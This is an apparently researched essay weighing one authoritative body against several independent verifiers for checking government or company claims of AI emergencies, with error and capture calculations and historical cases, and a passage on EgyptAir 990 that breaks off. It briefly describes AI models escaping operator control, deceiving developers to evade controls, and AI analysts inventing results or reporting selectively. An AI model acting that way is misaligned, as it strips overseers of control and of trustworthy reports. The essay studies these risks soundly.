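# Several Independent Verifiers or One Authoritative Body for Checking AI Emergency Claims

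## AI emergency claims and who could check them

An AI emergency claim is a public assertion, made by a government or company to justify exceptional measures, that an AI system has caused grave harm or is about to. Those measures might include ordering data centers offline, taking over a developer's systems, loosening surveillance rules or retaliating against another state. A verifier is a person or body that examines the evidence for such a claim and publishes a finding. A country could rely on a single authoritative body, whose finding is official, or on redundant verification, in which two or more verifiers examine the same claim separately.

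Emergency claims come in three main types, and each calls for different evidence. The first is that a system is acting outside human control. For example, a model may have copied itself to servers its developer does not run, or kept working after its operators told it to stop. Most of the evidence will be in the developer's own records: access logs, the permissions the model had, and the location of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

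A claim of an AI-run attack is harder to verify. The verifier has to establish whether an AI system, rather than a person, broke into a network or disabled a service, how independently it acted, and who started it. If the attacker used a developer's hosted model, the developer has account records and transcripts. But if the attacker ran a model with freely available weights on private hardware, no developer has a record, and the victim's logs may be the only evidence.

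Some emergency claims blame AI for a failure that everyone agrees happened, such as a power cut or grounded planes, and the dispute is over the cause. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts causation first among eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An incident in which AI played no causal part goes no further. The paper applies the criteria to ten incidents and invented variants of them. The method worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role could be seen in a specific chain of events. It worked less well for harm that builds up over millions of small interactions, where nobody can say of any single one whether the harm would have happened without the AI. This is mildly encouraging because most emergency claims concern sudden events, although ten cases tested on paper are not many.

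### Incentives and errors

Those who claim an AI emergency are rarely neutral. A government that persuades the public of one may obtain powers that its legislature would normally refuse, and may be able to blame a machine or a rival country for its own failure. Companies can also have reasons to raise false alarms. A company that has been hacked can look less careless to customers if it blames an unstoppable AI intruder instead of an unpatched server, and a developer might welcome restrictions on a competitor.

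Parties can also benefit from denying an emergency. A developer that admits its model escaped risks lawsuits, regulatory action and lost business. A minister who has just approved an AI tool for air traffic control will be reluctant to name it as the reason the planes stopped. The same party may exaggerate one month and play things down the next, so a verifier cannot simply discount every claim in one direction.

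A verifier can make a false confirmation, which accepts an emergency claim that is untrue, or a false dismissal, which rejects one that is true. After a false confirmation, the government holds powers without good reason and may be slow to give them back. Hospitals and banks lose any suspended service they depend on, the developer may go bankrupt, and if the claim named a foreign state, an innocent country may be attacked. After a false dismissal, the dangerous system keeps running or the intruders keep their access, log files expire, and the next person to raise the alarm is taken less seriously.

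Gomez and colleagues say officials should act before anyone has confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Wrongly dismissing a claim also does the most damage under these conditions. They affect who should check claims, since a verifier who hears only from the developer, or only from the victim, may have only part of the evidence.

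Whether it is worse to miss a real emergency or to confirm a false one depends on the measure that confirmation would authorize. Pausing one model for two days on a mistaken finding is a nuisance, but disabling another country's data centers could start a war. It would make sense to require more proof for measures that are harder to undo. Adding verifiers does not by itself reduce both risks, because if any one of them can confirm an emergency, they will confirm more real emergencies and more false ones.

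### The candidate verifiers

Capture is control or undue influence over a verifier by a party with a stake in its finding. It can occur without bribery. For example, a laboratory that needs a developer's permission to examine its next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. It therefore helps to ask what evidence each candidate verifier can obtain, whom it depends on, and what it would gain from confirming or rejecting the claim.

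A national official body can have the widest access to evidence, because a legislature can empower it to demand logs, question staff under oath and read classified material. But it depends on the government for its budget and appointments, and the government may be the claimant. Confirming an emergency could bring it more money and a larger remit, but it would have a motive to dismiss the claim if it had earlier passed the system as safe. An international body is less dependent on any one claimant, but it can investigate only where states let it in, and its largest funders may expect a say in its work.

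Other states' AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have the technical skill to check a claim. These government bodies test advanced models and may already have studied the one in question. They have no legal power over evidence in the claimant's country, so they rely on what the developer or the claimant will share and on what their own countries' intelligence services know. They also answer to governments with foreign-policy interests, so an ally's institute may be reluctant to embarrass the claimant, while a rival's may be eager to. A confirmation from a rival's institute would therefore be stronger evidence than one from an ally's.

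Academic laboratories can rerun a model if its weights are public, analyze samples of malicious code and look for mistakes in a published finding, but they cannot compel anyone to give them evidence. Many depend on companies for computing power and model access, and this dependence is the most likely starting point for capture. Academic researchers are also rewarded for publishing, and a paper that overturns an official finding counts for more than one that confirms it.

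The developer has the best evidence about the model itself. It holds the weights, transcripts and monitoring records, and it can replay the episode to see whether the model repeats the behavior. It also has the most obvious interest in the result, and it answers to investors and customers who share that interest. Even an honest developer may lack evidence about the harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that it may watch a model help with a weapon, or discover that someone has stolen the weights, and never see the damage, which happens on other people's systems.

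The victim, by contrast, can examine its own machines but often not the model that attacked them. Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, was in this position after an intrusion in 2026. A victim may also depend on its insurers, or on the model's developer as a supplier. It can excuse weak security by blaming a very capable attacker, or reassure customers by denying any attack.

Civil-society investigators, such as journalists, nonprofits and volunteers, work from open sources such as network measurements, leaked documents and witnesses. There may be few with AI expertise. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, surveyed efforts to collect AI incidents and found only two organizations actively gathering reports from the public. These investigators are free to publish what a government or developer would rather keep quiet. But they need donors and sources, and a group that campaigns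 against AI has its own reasons to want an emergency claim confirmed.

None of these candidates has both full access to the evidence and no stake in the answer. The developer and the victim are closest to the evidence and have the most to lose, while outsiders with less at stake see only what others choose to show them. Legal powers can give an official body more access, which is the main argument for having one, but they don't make it less dependent on the government.

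### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a run of technical failures led many Americans to suspect AI, and nearly all the answers came from the organizations whose systems had failed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, lists the failures. On November 11 a global outage hit Microsoft's email and office software. On November 13 a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on November 16. On November 17 Apple and Marriott had trouble, and an internal network for classified communication went down at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service.

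Sabin (2026) reports in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* that people quickly connected the grounded flights with an AI tool that the FAA was introducing. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked for briefings and said it was unclear whether there was "some malignant activity". Republican Senator Josh Hawley said it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the outages were unconnected.

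The government and the companies denied that the outages were linked and that there had been any cyberattack. Microsoft traced its trouble to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying over the summer, and said that AI and agents had not caused it. The administration said there was "zero" indication of a link or of bad actors. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack.

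There are decent reasons to believe the denials. Several organizations gave separate, mundane explanations, and Microsoft's was specific enough for an insider to contradict. Sabin also notes that the week had the most outages in 12 months but was far from unprecedented over a longer period. But outsiders had little to check, because Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for, and the companies added nothing when the Associated Press asked for more.

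The question "Was it AI?" was also ambiguous. The NSA said its network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped to find those flaws. The two statements are compatible, since patching is maintenance, but someone who heard only the first would have a different idea of AI's role in the outage from someone who heard only the second. A useful finding would have to distinguish between an AI agent that breaks a system, an attacker who uses AI, and a technician who breaks something while fixing a flaw that AI found.

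The wait for explanations also did harm. PeakMetrics, a firm that monitors social media, found that speculative posts about the Microsoft outage nearly tripled on the second day, when almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. The firm attributed about 30 percent of the conspiratorial posts across several outages to suspected bots. People apparently wrote most of them. During the outage at Workday, a business-software company, suspected bots wrote 34 percent of the conspiratorial posts, not much more than their 27 percent share of other posts. Tangermann describes shoppers panic-buying essentials while officials offered no unified account and anonymous insiders supplied the details.

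A real intrusion did come to light that month, when the public learned from *The New York Times* and an anonymous source that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. Grantham-Philips and colleagues do not connect the breach with the outages, but it is a reminder that a denial covers only the events it names.

### Official arrangements in late 2026

The closest existing laws cover incident reporting. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Gomez and colleagues found that in most cases both duties apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it has led to harm. The only trigger they found that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A model that escapes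 its operators' control but hurts nobody may therefore go unreported. Any report that is filed is still the developer's account of its own system, so someone else would have to check it.

Some public authorities could do part of that checking under powers they already have. Police and intelligence agencies can investigate an attack whether or not AI carried it out. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, although such an evaluation does not establish what happened in a particular incident. CSET has proposed an independent agency that would be closer to a dedicated verifier. It would investigate the root cause of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures, as accident boards do in transportation. Those boards often take a year or more to investigate a major accident. A government asking for emergency powers will want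 an answer within days, so the proposed agency would need a faster procedure for preliminary findings.

The main new arrangement between states is a channel for AI incidents, which the White House announced in September 2026 after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Some people have likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and announced a channel for "SI incidents", but China's list of the outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a channel for "AI incidents" and does not use the new term.

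Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of "incident" in the White House fact sheet, although the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

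By November 17, shortly before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had spoken of each side promptly warning the other about incidents involving its own models. The government sending such a warning would be best placed to know the facts but would also have plenty of reason to distort them. The other government would have to judge the warning from its own intelligence or ask for evidence that the sender might not want to give. A joint US-Chinese verifier looks unlikely for now. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

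## What extra verifiers do to error, capture and disagreement

Suppose three verifiers examine the same emergency claim. Each is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and one verifier's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The 10 percent figure is invented, because nobody has measured how often real verifiers of AI emergencies are wrong, but we can use it to calculate what the second and third verifiers add.

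### Combining three findings

A decision rule combines the verifiers' findings into one result. It could accept the claim if a majority of verifiers confirm it, if any one does, or only if all three do.

A majority of the three verifiers is wrong if two or all three err. The chance that a given pair errs while the third verifier is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent, and there are three possible pairs, which makes 2.7 percent. The chance that all three err is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8 percent of the time, in either direction, compared with 10 percent for one verifier.

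If one confirmation is enough, a false claim fails only when all three verifiers reject it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent of the time. The other 27.1 percent of false claims are confirmed. Only 0.1 percent of real emergencies are dismissed, because all three verifiers would have to miss them. If all three must confirm, 0.1 percent of false claims are confirmed and 27.1 percent of real emergencies are dismissed.

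How far to trust a confirmation also depends on what share of claims are true. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims are true. One verifier would confirm 90 of the true claims and 90 of the 900 false ones, so half of its confirmations would be wrong. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each rule.

| Decision rule | False confirmation | False dismissal | Confirmations that are correct, if one claim in ten is true |
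|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 29% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 79% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 99% |

Accepting confirmation from any one verifier, instead of requiring a majority, lowers the false dismissal rate by 2.7 percentage points and raises the false confirmation rate by 24.3 points, nine times as much. If true and false claims were equally common, the change would reduce expected harm only if missing a real emergency did more than nine times as much harm as confirming a false one. If one claim in ten is true, it would have to do more than 81 times as much, which is possible when confirmation leads to something mild, like a two-day pause of one model. At the same one-in-ten rate, requiring all three verifiers instead of a majority reduces expected harm if a false confirmation does more harm than a false dismissal,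 which seems a reasonable assumption for any measure that could start a war.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

With five verifiers, a majority would err 0.9 percent of the time, and with seven, 0.3 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. The theorem assumes that a group chooses by majority between two answers, exactly one of which is correct, and that each member has the same probability of being correct, greater than one half, independently of the others. Under these assumptions, for groups of odd size, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

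For n members, the probability that a majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k members who are right. If p is slightly above one half, adding members makes a correct majority more likely, just as tossing a coin weighted slightly toward heads more times makes it more likely that most tosses land heads.

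Verifiers will differ in skill, and adding less accurate ones can make a majority vote worse. Suppose an official body with full access to the logs is wrong 10 percent of the time, two outside groups that see much less are each wrong 30 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The two outside groups wrongly outvote the official body in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 8.1 percent of cases. The official body and exactly one outside group are wrong in another 4.2 percent, and all three are wrong in 0.9 percent. The majority is therefore wrong in 13.2 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the official body alone.

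In this example, two equally skilled newcomers improve the result only if each is wrong less than 25 percent of the time. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan give a more general condition in *Are Two Better than One*. Each member's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right, and adding two members helps if their combined weight exceeds that of any existing member. An error rate of 10 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and one of 25 percent means 3 to 1. Adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds, and 3 × 3 = 9, so two verifiers at 25 percent exactly match one at 10 percent. An official body could give the outsiders less weight instead of leaving them out, but it would need some idea of how good they are.

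Independence is harder to secure than equal skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods correlate people's judgments even if nobody influences anybody else, so verifiers who never talk to one another may still not be independent. Dietrich (2008) argues that Condorcet's two premises, competence and independence, are never justified at the same time. Verifiers may well be right more often than not across all claims, but bad evidence will make them err together. If we consider only claims with one particular body of evidence, their remaining mistakes may be independent, but each verifier is probably wrong if that evidence is misleading.

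### Common-cause error

Common-cause error is a mistake that several verifiers make because they share a source, method, tool or interest. Several intelligence services misjudged Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, partly because they relied on the same informant. In an AI emergency, the shared source might be access logs that an intruder has altered.

Suppose the shared evidence misleads every verifier 5 percent of the time, and otherwise each errs independently 10 percent of the time, as before. One verifier is then wrong 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7 percent of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 5.8 percent of the time. The group "cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. No number of verifiers brings the error rate below 5 percent, because the same evidence misleads them all.

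Requiring all three verifiers to confirm a claim now lets through 5.1 percent of false claims, about fifty times the 0.1 percent it let through when the verifiers were independent.

Shared error also makes unanimity less convincing. When the verifiers are independent, they all agree 73 percent of the time and are all wrong 0.1 percent of the time, so a unanimous finding is wrong about once in 730 times. When there is a 5 percent chance that the same evidence misleads them all, a unanimous finding is wrong about once in 15 times. A two-to-one finding is wrong one time in ten in either case, because the verifiers can split only when the evidence has not misled all of them. A unanimous panel working from one set of logs therefore deserves only a little more confidence than a divided one.

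Separate evidence helps more as the panel grows. Suppose five verifiers have separate evidence, which misleads each of them independently 5 percent of the time. Each verifier is still wrong 14.5 percent of the time, but the majority is wrong only 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent when they share the same evidence. In a dispute about the developer's logs, one verifier who can bring the victim's network records may be more useful than several who reread the logs.

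### Twenty-seven versions of one program

People who share nothing but the problem can also fail on the same cases. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, a method for making critical software reliable. Separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Estimates of the method's reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

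Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each version. They then ran all 27 versions on one million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

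The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. The researchers did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students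 gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

Voting still helped a lot. The published counts imply that an average version failed in about 700 cases in a million, while two or more versions in an average trio failed together in about 37. Redundancy therefore made failure roughly 19 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, the trio would have failed in about one case in a million, making failure more than 600 times rarer.

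Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson described it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. They had already said in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs and that the method could still work with more versions.

The finding probably applies to verifiers too, although the effect may differ in size. Some questions about AI incidents are hard for everybody, such as whether a person was steering an AI agent during an attack, and verifiers with similar training may well reach the same wrong answer. Unlike the programs, though, verifiers can read each other's reasoning. A voting system compares only outputs, but an investigator who reads another's report may notice a mistake like the one about the cosines.

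Shared failures are also harder to measure among verifiers than among the programs. It took a million tests to measure how often the programs failed together, and there may be only a few AI emergencies in a decade. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for software, experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. A government that says its verifiers are independent will usually be relying on their separate staffs and budgets, but the two universities had those too, and their programs still failed together.

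### Capture

Suppose that a party with a stake in the finding has a 20 percent chance of capturing any given verifier, and that capturing one does not help it capture another. The party would capture a single authoritative body 20 percent of the time. With three verifiers, it would capture exactly two 9.6 percent of the time (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and all three 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so it would control a majority 10.4 percent of the time. But it would capture at least one verifier 48.8 percent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

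One captured verifier can be enough to decide the outcome, depending on the decision rule. If any one verifier may confirm, a government that wants emergency powers has a 48.8 percent chance of securing a confirmation through capture alone. If all must confirm, a developer that wants to bury the claim has the same chance of securing a veto. A majority rule is more robust, but one captured verifier still makes a wrong result more likely. When the truth is not what the capturing party wants, a mistake by either of the two honest verifiers gives that party a majority. This happens 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent when no verifier is captured.

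When honest error and capture are combined, a party that wants the wrong finding gets it from a single body 28 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) and from a majority of three about 19 percent of the time. Redundancy still helps, but much less than it did against honest error alone. It would help even less if the party could capture all three verifiers at once, for example because they all needed the same developer's permission to examine its models.

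Dividing the work may make capture itself less likely. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models self-interested regulators who may strike a private deal with the firm they oversee, for example by offering to hide damaging information in exchange for payment. To prevent this, the public authority has to make honest reporting worth more to the regulator than the deal. The model's main result is that splitting tasks and monitoring technology among several regulators can reduce their room for such deals and make the deals easier to prevent.

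In a simplified example with invented numbers, a developer would save $10 million by hiding either of two pieces of evidence and $30 million by hiding both. A verifier who holds both could demand up to $30 million. If two verifiers hold one piece each, neither knows whether the developer has already bought the other's silence. A verifier who wants to be sure that the developer will accept can therefore ask for at most $10 million, so the legislature needs to outbid two bribes of $10 million instead of one of $30 million.

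Laffont and Martimort say their result holds as long as regulators make only offers that the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics. A verifier willing to risk refusal by asking for a larger bribe would weaken the result.

The model only partly applies to AI emergencies, because its regulators have different tasks and information, whereas redundant verifiers share the same task. If two verifiers held the same logs, the developer would have to silence both, but each would know exactly what the other could reveal, so this case needs a different analysis. The model fits better if one verifier examines the developer's records and the other examines the victim's network, although neither could then catch the other's honest mistakes.

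It also requires a public authority that can reward truthful reports and wants to receive them, which may not hold when the government itself is making the emergency claim. It does not cover capture that involves no deal, such as when a laboratory softens a finding to keep its access to a developer's models.

### How redundancy can backfire

The worst effects of an additional verifier discussed so far are a weak vote and an opening for capture. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that additional people can also damage the work of those already there. He wrote the paper after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites, and he described three ways in which more guards could reduce security.

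The first is common-mode failure, in which one component's failure disables the rest. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40 percent of engine failures destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. An extra engine helps if the others fail without damaging it, but it can also fail and destroy them. If each engine had the verifiers' 10 percent failure rate, the plane would crash 10 percent of the time with one engine, 8.2 percent with two and 11.5 percent with three. Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to put two engines on the 777.

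An extra guard could be an infiltrator, just as an extra engine could catch fire. An extra verifier could leak the investigation's notes, so that intruders learn which traces to erase before anyone else has copied them. An influential verifier could also sway the others by announcing a finding early. Both risks grow with the number of people who have access, but they are easier to contain than an engine fire, because verifiers can reduce them by copying the evidence first and keeping their findings separate until everyone has finished.

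Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, in which people may do a job less carefully because they know others are doing it too. In the running example, a little shirking would cancel the benefit of redundancy. If having two colleagues raised each verifier's error rate from 10 to 20 percent, a majority would err 10.4 percent of the time, slightly more than one careful verifier alone.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, objected that Sagan's results depended on assumptions for which there was no public data. Sagan's shirking model started with one guard who was 75 percent effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joined, so six guards were useless. Bunn changed the model so that each new guard multiplied the others' effectiveness by 0.85. The whole force then became far more effective than it ever was in Sagan's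 version, and its effectiveness never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's effectiveness quickly rose to almost 100 percent.

Bunn also pointed out that adding guards can improve each guard's performance. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task. He recommended using data from exercises with mock attackers to find out which effects were stronger. Staged emergency claims, some true and some false, could provide similar data on verifiers.

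Whether verifiers shirk probably depends on what they stand to gain. An institute that expects its government to follow the lead agency anyway may do little more than read the agency's report. Academics, who gain more by proving the report wrong, have less reason to shirk.

The last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because a backup makes them feel safe. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a rocket joint. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer had supported a delay, but they changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second O-ring, which the cold had also affected. Other accounts of the disaster emphasize pressure to launch, or an engineering culture that had come to treat such risks as normal.

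Overcompensation may be the most relevant of the three to emergency powers. A legislature could decide that having three verifiers made it safe to let a confirmation trigger drastic measures automatically. If all three relied on the developer's logs, the legislature would be making the same mistake as the managers.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation of Sagan's ideas in which officials hire more guards whenever security seems too low. Infiltration made the policy backfire, because hiring outran the managers' ability to supervise and officials responded to each decline by hiring more. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse, but it didn't make security fall. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to one. When supervision grew along with the guard force, hiring worked again.

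A simulation like this mostly shows what follows from its assumptions. This one assumed, for example, that a guard's effectiveness could never fall below 55 percent, which partly explains why shirking had so little effect. Still, it suggests limiting the number of verifiers to as many as somebody can vet and coordinate.

### Honest disagreement

Three honest verifiers, each wrong 10 percent of the time, all give the right answer in 72.9 percent of cases and all give the wrong one in 0.1 percent. In the other 27 percent, one of them dissents. With five verifiers, at least one dissents 41 percent of the time, and with seven, 52 percent. As the panel grows, the majority becomes more reliable, but the public sees more disagreement. A dissent is therefore poor evidence of incompetence or capture. Even so, anyone who dislikes the majority's finding can present a dissent as proof that nobody knows,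 a tactic also used in the dispute over who shot down Flight MH17.

For some questions, 27 percent is too low. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Three of those teams picked at random would disagree about two times in three. A 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same question about immigration and also found large differences in the size of the effect.

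The same pattern appears in brain imaging. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making risky choices. The teams had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about whether particular brain regions had been active, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* reports that they did not agree on the answers. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* found that the choice of method could change the results even with simulated scans, where analysts had fewer decisions to make than in a real study.

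Most of these analysts made no crude mistakes. They had to decide which cases to exclude, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use, and each decision had several defensible options. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, trace part of the spread to three pitfalls and suggest ways to avoid them.

These studies mostly concern statistical effects in noisy data, but some emergency claims depend on simpler facts. Investigators with full access should usually agree on whether a model's weights were on a particular outside server. A government should expect honest verifiers to differ on questions that require more interpretation, such as whether AI caused an outage or how independently a model acted.

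### AI analysts

AI systems can now do this kind of analysis, so a verifier could order dozens of analyses in an afternoon. Bertran and colleagues had four language models test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, including the soccer data, in 4,946 runs. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, including some with invented results. The results of the 3,303 runs that passed still differed, on one dataset even in the direction of the effect.

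Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and others to search hard for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points across the runs and datasets they compared. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs by agents told to seek support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

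Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents opposing beliefs could be enough to make them reach opposing conclusions. They assigned the agents views on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The agents reached opposing conclusions even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real link.

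The difference between the two studies may come from the amount of searching. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposite beliefs got almost identical results in the first round. The gap widened as they tried more models, and again when they chose which result to report. A verifier who commits to a method before seeing any results would have less opportunity to drift this way.

Commitment has limits because nobody can list every choice in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 analytic decisions from their agents, that about a third of these did not fit the categories they had prepared, and that one such decision changed a conclusion.

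Reviewers are not much help against selective reporting. Of the 160 analyses by Miao and colleagues' agents, 86 percent passed a review by another AI system. Human experts reviewed 40 of them, and most of the experts found no major error in 78 percent. The reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, so they could not know that the agent had tried 99 others.

This makes verifier shopping, or choosing or citing only the verifier whose finding suits one's interest, very cheap. If 20 independent analysts are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. An analysis in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so 20 would cost less than $35. Examining a hacked network is harder than analyzing a survey, but a government or developer could still commission many AI analyses and publish the one it liked.

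The same low cost makes a partial defense possible. Miao and colleagues propose running many AI analyses of the same data and calculating how often they produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one. When they applied this test to the human immigration study, 13.5 percent of the researchers' analyses fell among the most extreme 5 percent of the AI results. A verifier could use the test to see whether a finding was typical or depended on an unusual set of choices.

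Comparing the AI analysts' results would not reveal a mistake they all shared. Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots from their training data. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model's results could change between runs with identical settings, and it recommends using models from at least two providers. Even then, all analyses of an altered log would start from the same false record.

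## EgyptAir Flight 990: two national findings from the same evidence

Early on October 31, 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo crashed into the Atlantic south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people aboard. American and Egyptian investigators studied the same recordings and wreckage. The Americans concluded that one of the pilots had put the plane into a dive, while the Egyptians thought its controls might have failed. Air-crash investigation is a compromise between a single authoritative body and redundant verification. One state makes the official finding, and others may publish their disagreement alongside it.

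### One lead and several participants

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating crashes. The state where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. If the plane comes down outside any state's territory, the state that registered it leads, but it may delegate all or part of the work to another state. The states that designed, built or operated the plane can each appoint an accredited representative, who may bring advisers from industry, examine the wreckage and see the evidence. There is no vote on the cause, but these states have 60 days to comment on the draft report. The lead state must then either amend the report to reflect their comments or, if those states wish, append the comments to it.

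The 767 was registered in Egypt and crashed in international waters, so Egypt was entitled to lead the investigation. It gave up that role the same day. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* quotes its chairman's fax authorizing the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to conduct the investigation. Ukraine later handed the Flight MH17 investigation to the Netherlands in a similar way.

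Egypt appointed an accredited representative, EgyptAir supplied technical experts, and Egyptians sat on every NTSB working group. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority says it had expected "a partnership between equals", but the NTSB considered itself fully responsible for the investigation. Annex 13 supports the NTSB's view, since a state that delegates an investigation becomes a participant in it.

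### The shared evidence

Most of the evidence came from the two flight recorders, which the US Navy raised from the seabed within two weeks. The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) uses them to reconstruct the flight almost second by second. The plane was cruising at 33,000 feet when the captain left for the toilet at 1:48 a.m. The relief first officer was in the co-pilot's seat. He belonged to the second crew that the long flight required, and he had asked to start his shift early. At 1:48:40 he said quietly in Arabic, "I rely on God", which he would repeat ten times.

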